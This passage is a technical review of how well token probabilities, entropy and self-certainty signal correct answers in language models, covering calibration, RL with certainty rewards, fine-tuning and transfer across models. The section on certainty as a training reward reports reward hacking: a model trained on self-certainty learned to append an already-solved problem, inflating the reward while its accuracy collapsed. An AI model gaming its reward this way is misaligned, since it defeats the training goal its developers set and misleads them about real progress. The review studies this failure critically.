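Zhou and colleagues built a method that uses early and late tokens differently. It samples until 32 responses have a high logit gap in their first 1,000 tokens, or until it reaches 256 responses in total, so harder questions get more attempts. It then ranks the responses using their last 500 tokens and weights their votes by rank. The method reached 79.5% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens used to generate 256 responses.

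Most of that saving has little to do with certainty. Plain majority voting over a fixed 32 responses reached 78.3% accuracy with 12.5% of the tokens. Using early certainty to decide how many responses to sample, and then taking a plain majority vote, raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, to 78.4%, and used 17.6% of the tokens. The late weighting added the other 1.1 points. Certainty is a stronger signal of difficulty than of correctness, but its weaker signal of correctness improved accuracy more here.

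### Does certainty follow the reasoning?

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether these scores depend on the logic connecting one step to the next. They sampled ten responses per question from three models and selected the most confident by self-certainty, log-probability or entropy. Then they recalculated the confidence after breaking the links between steps. In one test, the model scored each step without the steps before it. In another, they shuffled the steps, and in a third, they scored the responses with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. If confidence measured sound reasoning, these changes should make the selected answers much less accurate.

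They report an average loss of under one percentage point and conclude that the scores mostly measure local fluency. But their text doesn't match their tables. In the tables, mean accuracy over the three models fell by 0.5 points with shuffled steps, 1.5 with isolated steps and 3.5 with the small scoring model. The text gives Qwen3-8B's largest loss with the small model as 3.9 points, on GPQA-Diamond, but in the table its accuracy on that benchmark falls from 52.0% to 32.8%.

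A small drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret when accuracy had little room to fall. Qwen3-8B got about 95% of one set of mathematics problems right no matter how Kim and Kim disrupted the scoring, probably because nearly all ten responses to choose from were right. At the other extreme, the responses selected from Phi-3.5-mini were right on 21.7% of GPQA-Diamond questions, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

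Kim and Kim propose subtracting half of the confidence that remains when the scoring model sees neither the question nor the earlier steps. They say this selects better answers than self-certainty does, but in their table it does slightly worse on all five question sets when the responses are intact. The shuffling result is still a problem for anyone who treats self-certainty as a check on an argument, and it fits the weak within-question ranking that Zhou and colleagues measured.

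### Certainty as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each response a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually comes from comparing the answer with a reference. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced it with self-certainty, so the model needed no reference answers. If $u_i$ is the self-certainty of response $i$, the training signal is

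$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the responses to the same question. Scores of 24, 25 and 26 on an easy question produce the same signals as 14, 15 and 16 on a hard one. The formula removes differences in difficulty between questions, so this kind of training has to rely on the weaker within-question information.

It worked surprisingly well at first. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. MATH500 and GSM8K test mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

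| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Reference answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Some of the gain may come from better-formed output. A smaller version of the model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it mostly produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat prompts. A reward can discourage nonsense even if it is no higher for right answers than for plausible wrong ones. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty is low for responses that never reach an answer.

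A model can also learn to exploit the reward. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to append an extra problem that it had already solved. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when they computed the reward with the model in training.

Longer training runs suggest that updating the scorer only delays the drop in accuracy. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with five rewards based on certainty or on agreement among samples. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding sequence probability made responses too short, and rewarding low entropy made them repetitive. Accuracy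 declined more slowly when the reward was self-certainty or majority voting.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found the same pattern in programming. Between training steps 10 and 100, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, but problem-solving did not improve. With an ordinary correctness reward, self-certainty ended at 24.5.

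### Do models become confidently wrong?

The mathematics gives a reason to expect it. Suppose the reward is 1 for agreeing with the majority answer and 0 otherwise, and the majority answer has probability $p$. If training reached the optimum for that reward, He and colleagues show that the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its previous state. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 0.60 goes to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

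He et al. checked this by training on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with a reward for high log-probability. In 22 cases the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding certainty can entrench errors, although it comes from one small model that was trained on the same problem a hundred times.

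The effect on other questions can be different. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where the most rewarded response was mostly wrong, its greedy answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. They explain that becoming more certain helps wherever the model already leans towards the right answer. This is also why the early gains can be real.

Rescaling the reward doesn't solve the problem. *Know When to Explore* (2025) found that its certainty signal was prone to exploitation, so the researchers standardized it across the responses to each question and limited it to between 0 and 1. This stops extreme values from dominating but doesn't change which response ranks first.

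Zhao and colleagues found that after they trained a model on self-certainty, its right and wrong answers on MATH500 differed more clearly in self-certainty than those of a model trained with reference answers, even though its confidence was higher overall. But they pooled answers to different problems, so the model may only have become better at separating easy problems from hard ones. Measuring the within-question AUROC before and after training, along with the share of wrong answers above a fixed confidence, would show whether it also became better at separating right from wrong answers to the same problem.

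## How the signal changes with training, model and task

If answers above a certain score are right 95% of the time, that result is established only for the model and questions tested. The same threshold works elsewhere only if the scores keep their numerical values. Ranking answers by score is more robust because it depends only on their order. Further training, a different model or a different kind of question can make either the threshold or the ranking unreliable.

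### Training on human feedback

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat model by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then rewarding the responses that people prefer. This reward can favor different probabilities from those learned in pretraining. If 70% of raters prefer the answer "Canberra" and 30% prefer "Sydney", always answering "Canberra" gets the highest average reward, whereas pretraining on text with the same split would teach the model to give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. Developers also penalize the model for moving too far from its pretrained state, so the probability usually stays below 1.

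Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested one fine-tuned model in 2022 and found it quite miscalibrated, according to *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024). In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues looked for prompts that get models trained on human feedback to state a better-calibrated confidence. These results concern calibration and don't show whether the probabilities still rank right answers above wrong ones.

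Plaut and colleagues tested both properties on 14 chat models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions and two prompt wordings. They recorded the probability of the answer letter and, for the 12 open models, its logit. The table gives the averages for eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probability | AUROC, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.633 |
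| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | – |

Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but their probabilities still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They did this better than chance in 99 of 100 tests for the ten most accurate models, but in only 20 of 40 for the other four.

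Across the 14 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC and −0.21 with calibration error. Plaut and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they will get better at ranking their answers but not at calibration. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.94 for the correlation with AUROC and from −0.67 to 0.36 for the correlation with calibration error, so more accurate models could still be considerably better calibrated. Several of the models also come from the same family, so there are fewer than 14 independent cases.

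Accuracy is a rough guide to how well any single model's token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76, so SOLAR's probabilities gave a much weaker warning of wrong answers.

In the logit column, the top logit predicted correctness less well than the probability did for 10 of the 12 open models, with a gap of 0.09 for Llama 3 70B. If the size of the top logit carried extra information about correctness, it might be expected to do better. The result therefore counts against the argument that softmax throws away the strength of evidence, but only in its simplest form, because the comparison used one raw logit and did not test the LogTokU formulas.

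Miscalibration has a practical cost even when the ranking is good. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and abstaining scores 0. Answering pays if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the model's probabilities are calibrated, a user could therefore set the threshold at 0.50 for $c = 1$ and 0.67 for $c = 2$ without any labelled answers. An overconfident model would answer too often under this rule. Plaut and colleagues instead chose the threshold using 20 labelled questions, and abstention improved the scores substantially at both penalties. Twenty questions may be enough for a rule this coarse, though they are too few to estimate a 1% error rate accurately.

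The study didn't include pretrained versions of the same models, so its results can't show how much of the ranking was lost in post-training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions and found that, after tuning, entropy correlated less strongly with F1 in both Llama 2 models but slightly more strongly in Mistral 7B.

### Fine-tuning for one task

Many users fine-tune a model on examples of their own task. This training uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so one might hope that the probabilities remain a good guide to whether an answer is right. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested six models, from the small BART Base to Qwen2.5-14B, on English–Afrikaans translation, SQuAD questions and GSM8K mathematics problems. It measured the prediction-rejection ratio for each of 12 scores before and after fine-tuning.

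After fine-tuning, the ratio got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in the other 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that got worse and 47 of those that got better. The researchers conclude that nobody can predict from the original model whether fine-tuning will help or harm a score.

That conclusion may be too gloomy. These are the changes for the mean log-probability:

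| Model | Translation | SQuAD | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | +0.209 | +0.626 | −0.467 |
| Flan-T5 Base | +0.335 | +0.128 | −0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.092 | +0.081 | −0.257 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.117 | +0.574 | −0.292 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.098 | +0.105 | +0.129 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.155 | +0.126 | +0.220 |

For mean token entropy, the changes for BART are −0.208, −0.638 and +0.467, almost exactly the same numbers with the signs reversed. The other models show the same reversal. The two scores normally rank answers in much the same way, so a real change should move both in the same direction. The program probably treated high entropy as high confidence, which would make an improvement in entropy appear as a decline. Most of the other scores follow one pattern or the other. If the program did make this error, the near-even split between better and worse is weak evidence about the effect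 of fine-tuning. By mean log-probability alone, the ratio improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, including all six for SQuAD.

The GSM8K results for BART and Flan-T5 also look odd. For both models, all 12 scores rose or fell by between 0.467 and 0.484. Scores built in such different ways should not change by such similar amounts. Perhaps these small models solve almost none of the problems, so the ratio depends on a few right answers.

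Much of the change seems to come early. Before fine-tuning, some of the models weren't really attempting the task, so their confidence meant little. Between the end of the first pass through the training data and the end of training, the ratio fell in 110 of 216 cases, but only two differences were significant. The ratio could still drop by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next.

Training can make a confidence threshold unreliable, whichever way the disputed signs are resolved. The mean log-probability tended to rise with each training pass, whether or not the answers got better. For Llama on SQuAD, 51% of the test answers became more confident but less accurate between the first pass and the end of training. When asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place, one model began with a correct "yes" at a confidence of 0.39 and ended with a wrong "no" at 0.70. A threshold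 of 0.50 would have rejected the right answer and later accepted the wrong one.

The loss is still proper, so the cause is probably the amount of data. Repeated passes over a small set of examples let a model fit them almost perfectly, the same problem that Błasiok and colleagues describe in older image classifiers. In the fine-tuning study, using 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations, and in 13 when the number of training steps stayed the same. Every round of fine-tuning therefore requires a new threshold and a new test of the ranking.

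### Two models from one family

The signal can differ greatly even between models with similar training. Besides their estimates for whole datasets, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro measured how well single scores identify wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC on MATH, a set of competition problems. Summed entropy is the sum of the token entropies rather than their average, and mean surprisal is the negative mean log-probability.

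| Model | Mean entropy | Highest entropy | Summed entropy | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.876 | 0.920 | 0.933 | 0.875 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.570 | 0.539 | 0.601 | 0.569 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.556 | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.540 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.552 | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.527 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.774 | 0.814 | 0.914 | 0.413 |

The highest entropy in a solution separates right answers from wrong ones very well for Qwen3-4B but hardly at all for the larger Qwen3-8B. Mean entropy still works as a signal for Qwen3-8B, with scores of 0.773 on GSM8K and 0.794 on the harder OlympiadBench, so the failure is specific to this model on this set of questions. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro do not explain it, and they list the differences between models as their main open question.

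For Llama and Gemma, the result depends on how the token entropies are summarized. Mean entropy is close to guessing, while the highest entropy has an AUROC above 0.83. For GPT-OSS-20B, mean surprisal is worse than guessing, and its AUROC falls to 0.333 on GSM8K, where the wrong solution had the higher mean log-probability in two out of three pairs of right and wrong solutions. On OlympiadBench, the same score has an AUROC of 0.764. A user who tested it on OlympiadBench and then applied it to GSM8K would have favored wrong answers over right ones.

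Summed entropy is the most dependable score in the table, but part of its success may come from length, since a longer response has more entropies to add. The study stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, and a response that reached this limit would often be wrong because it had no final answer. The result might not hold with a higher limit.

Sampling temperature also matters. On 500 MATH problems, the AUROC of mean surprisal for Phi-3.5-mini rose from 0.63–0.66 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.71–0.74 at 1.0. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining their classifier whenever the serving configuration changes. The scores ranked in roughly the same order at all four temperatures tested, though, so a user would have chosen the same kind of score at any of them.

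One way to account for differences in overall confidence between models is to compare each token only with the rest of its own answer. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) subtract the answer's mean log-probability from each token's log-probability and divide by the standard deviation. Their score, TokenProbe, is the share of tokens with a result above zero.

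If four tokens have log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −2.1, the mean is −0.6 and three of the tokens are above it, so the score is 0.75. If post-training divided all four numbers by ten, the model would look far more confident, but the score would not change. This protects the score from the kind of drift that makes a fixed threshold unreliable, but it also means the score doesn't measure how confident the model is overall. It describes the shape of the distribution, and is high when a few very unlikely tokens pull the mean down.

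Zeng and colleagues studied five models on four sets of mathematics problems. Across all of them, a higher share went with higher accuracy and shorter responses. For two Qwen models, the quarter of responses with the highest share had 31.4% higher accuracy and 57% fewer tokens than the quarter with the lowest. The share was also 3–20% higher in the final answer than in the reasoning before it.

These comparisons pool different questions, so they may mostly reflect the difference between easy and hard problems. The evidence about single tokens is even weaker. In one response, the word "Wait" had normalized scores of +0.47 and +0.22 where it introduced a useful check, and −3.87 and −4.13 where the model went back over steps it had already settled. These four tokens illustrate the pattern well, but they come from one response and can't establish that it is general.

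### From short answers to long ones

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, using two Llama 2 chat models and Mistral 7B. PreciseWikiQA requires short facts, and LongWiki requires long answers. RAGTruth tests whether a response sticks to the documents supplied with the question. NonExistentRefusal contains questions about things that don't exist, and the model is right if it rejects the false premise. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three models. Claim-conditioned probability uses the ten most likely tokens at each position and counts only alternatives that would contradict what the model wrote.

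| Score | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | RAGTruth | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Self-certainty | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Most of these scores work best on short factual answers, as earlier studies also found. On RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, the number of tokens in an answer is a better predictor of correctness than its sequence probability, and perplexity does slightly worse than chance.

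The length baseline is strong on RAGTruth because longer responses contained more unsupported statements. For the larger Llama model, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained at least one, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Word overlap can't explain the baseline's strength, because people labelled these responses. Among responses of similar length, sequence probability still worked for Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but was near or below chance for both Llama models.

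LongWiki uses a measure called F1@32, which has little in common with the F1 of short answers. A judging model splits the response into $m$ separate claims and checks how many of them, $s$, have support in Wikipedia. Then

$$P = \frac{s}{m}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{s}{32},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@32 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The recall term rewards a response for each supported claim up to 32, regardless of how many the question needs. A response with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.31, so its F1@32 is 0.48. When calculating AUROC, the study treats any score below 0.5 as an error, which would include this response. A response with 40 claims, 16 of them unsupported, scores 0.67 and would count as correct.

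This affects which model scores higher. The larger Llama model had higher precision (0.42 against 0.37), but it made about 19 claims per response, compared with 35 for the smaller one, so its mean F1@32 was lower (0.31 against 0.38). A weak result on LongWiki may partly mean that token probabilities don't predict how much a model will write, so it is not good evidence that they fail to detect false claims.

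Agnimo and colleagues also tested whether the ranking of the scores carries over to other tasks and models. They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, $\tau$ was between 0.09 and 0.13, so about 55% of pairs kept their order, barely more than chance. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, $\tau$ was 0.71 for LongWiki and 0.66 for PreciseWikiQA, but only 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for NonExistentRefusal. Choosing a score by its results on another task is therefore close to choosing at random, while results from another model on the same task are somewhat useful.

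The three models are old and were wrong on 86–93% of the answers counted on PreciseWikiQA and 83–96% on NonExistentRefusal. For the smaller Llama model, the second AUROC depends on only 72 right answers. Newer models might give more stable rankings, but the study can't show whether they would.

### Several right answers, or an unclear question

A threshold can also fail because of the kind of question a task contains. Goloburda and colleagues isolated this effect by using three versions of each question. For example, the first version could ask which city hosted the 1900 Summer Olympics, the second could ask for any city that has hosted the Summer Olympics, and the third could ask which city hosted them that year, without saying which year. The first has one right answer, the second has many, and the third can't be answered without more information. GPT-5 drafted the versions and people checked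 them, which left 539 questions of each type.

When a question has several good answers, the model splits the probability among them, as in the earlier question about American presidents. Five equally good answers might each get only 0.20, so a threshold of 0.30 chosen on questions with one right answer would reject them all.

Goloburda and colleagues tested four open models and GPT-4.1. The table gives the mean prediction-rejection ratio. A judging model marked each answer right or wrong. For an unclear question, only a request for clarification counted as right.

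| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

The second column contains only questions with several right answers, so the loss doesn't come from mixing them with easier ones. Some of these questions have two good answers and others have many, which changes the probabilities without changing the chance of being right. As with the president question, grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, and semantic entropy loses about as much as the token scores. Accuracy and answer length were similar for the two types of question, so neither is likely to explain much of the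 loss.

Unclear questions cause the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it, with lower uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers, so a threshold that catches ordinary mistakes would miss many of these. The probabilities are accurate in one sense, since they correctly predict that the model will keep giving the same answer, but they don't indicate that the user may have meant something else.

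Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report a more severe failure in *The Illusion of Certainty*. According to Goloburda and colleagues, the paper found that uncertainty scores can do little better than random when a question reasonably allows more than one answer, and it gives a theoretical explanation. The ratios of about 0.4 in the table are well above random, so the scores weaken under these conditions but don't always fall that far.

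An average over models can hide large differences in how well stated confidence works. On questions with one right answer, the ratio for stated confidence was 0.855 with GPT-4.1 but 0.427 with Llama-3.1-8B. On questions with several right answers, stated confidence stayed competitive for GPT-4.1 but collapsed for Llama-3.3-70B, so the fall in its average ratio to 0.262 partly depends on which models were tested.

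### Answers that should be random

When someone asks a model to flip a coin, "heads" is a valid answer, but a fair flip would produce it only half the time. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave ten prompts of this kind to GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model. They sampled each prompt five times, then repeated the test with words such as "fair" or "randomly" added. This table gives the mean probability of the model's chosen token for the three prompts with the fewest possible outcomes.

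| Prompt | Fair value | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, with instruction | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

When asked to flip a coin, both models answered "heads" every time, and when asked to roll a die, both always answered 4. Every response across the ten prompts was valid, so measuring only correctness would have revealed no problem. Asking for a fair or random result made the answers a little more random in some cases but made DeepSeek's less random in others. When DeepSeek was told to pick a playing card uniformly at random, the probability of its chosen card rose from 0.60 to 0.99.

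The DeepSeek probabilities for the die don't fit its output. If the model had sampled from probabilities averaging 0.30 and 0.59, the chance of ten 4s in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000. The API may have returned different probabilities from the ones used to choose the token. GPT-4.1 has no such mismatch on this prompt.

A token probability of 0.96 therefore means that the model will probably write "4", not that a die will probably land on 4. If the user asks for the chance of rolling a 4, high confidence is appropriate because "one in six" is the fixed right answer. A program makes a mistake if it treats the distribution over outcomes as the model's forecast. Toney-Wails and Wails cite a related study by Lovering and colleagues (2025) in which the prompt stated the odds, for example 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones in a bag. The probabilities that models gave to "red" and "blue" didn't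 match the stated proportions either.

The test doesn't include a pretrained version of either model, so the results can't show whether post-training causes the bias. The bias could also come from human text, which may favour "heads". Five samples per prompt is also very few, although the coin probabilities are so extreme that more samples would hardly matter there.

### How far this reaches to newer models

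Most of the evidence on transfer comes from open models with fewer than about 20 billion parameters. The newest proprietary model in these comparisons is GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and the programming tests by Bouchard and colleagues included models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the tests on many later models. OpenAI's reasoning models, for instance, don't return token probabilities.

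The trend Plaut and colleagues found suggests that more capable models should be better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones. But they limit this prediction to the fine-tuning methods of the time, and developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning with long written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B is the model in this group closest to that kind of training. Its results partly support the prediction and partly count against it, with an AUROC of 0.914 for summed entropy on MATH and 0.333 for mean surprisal on GSM8K.
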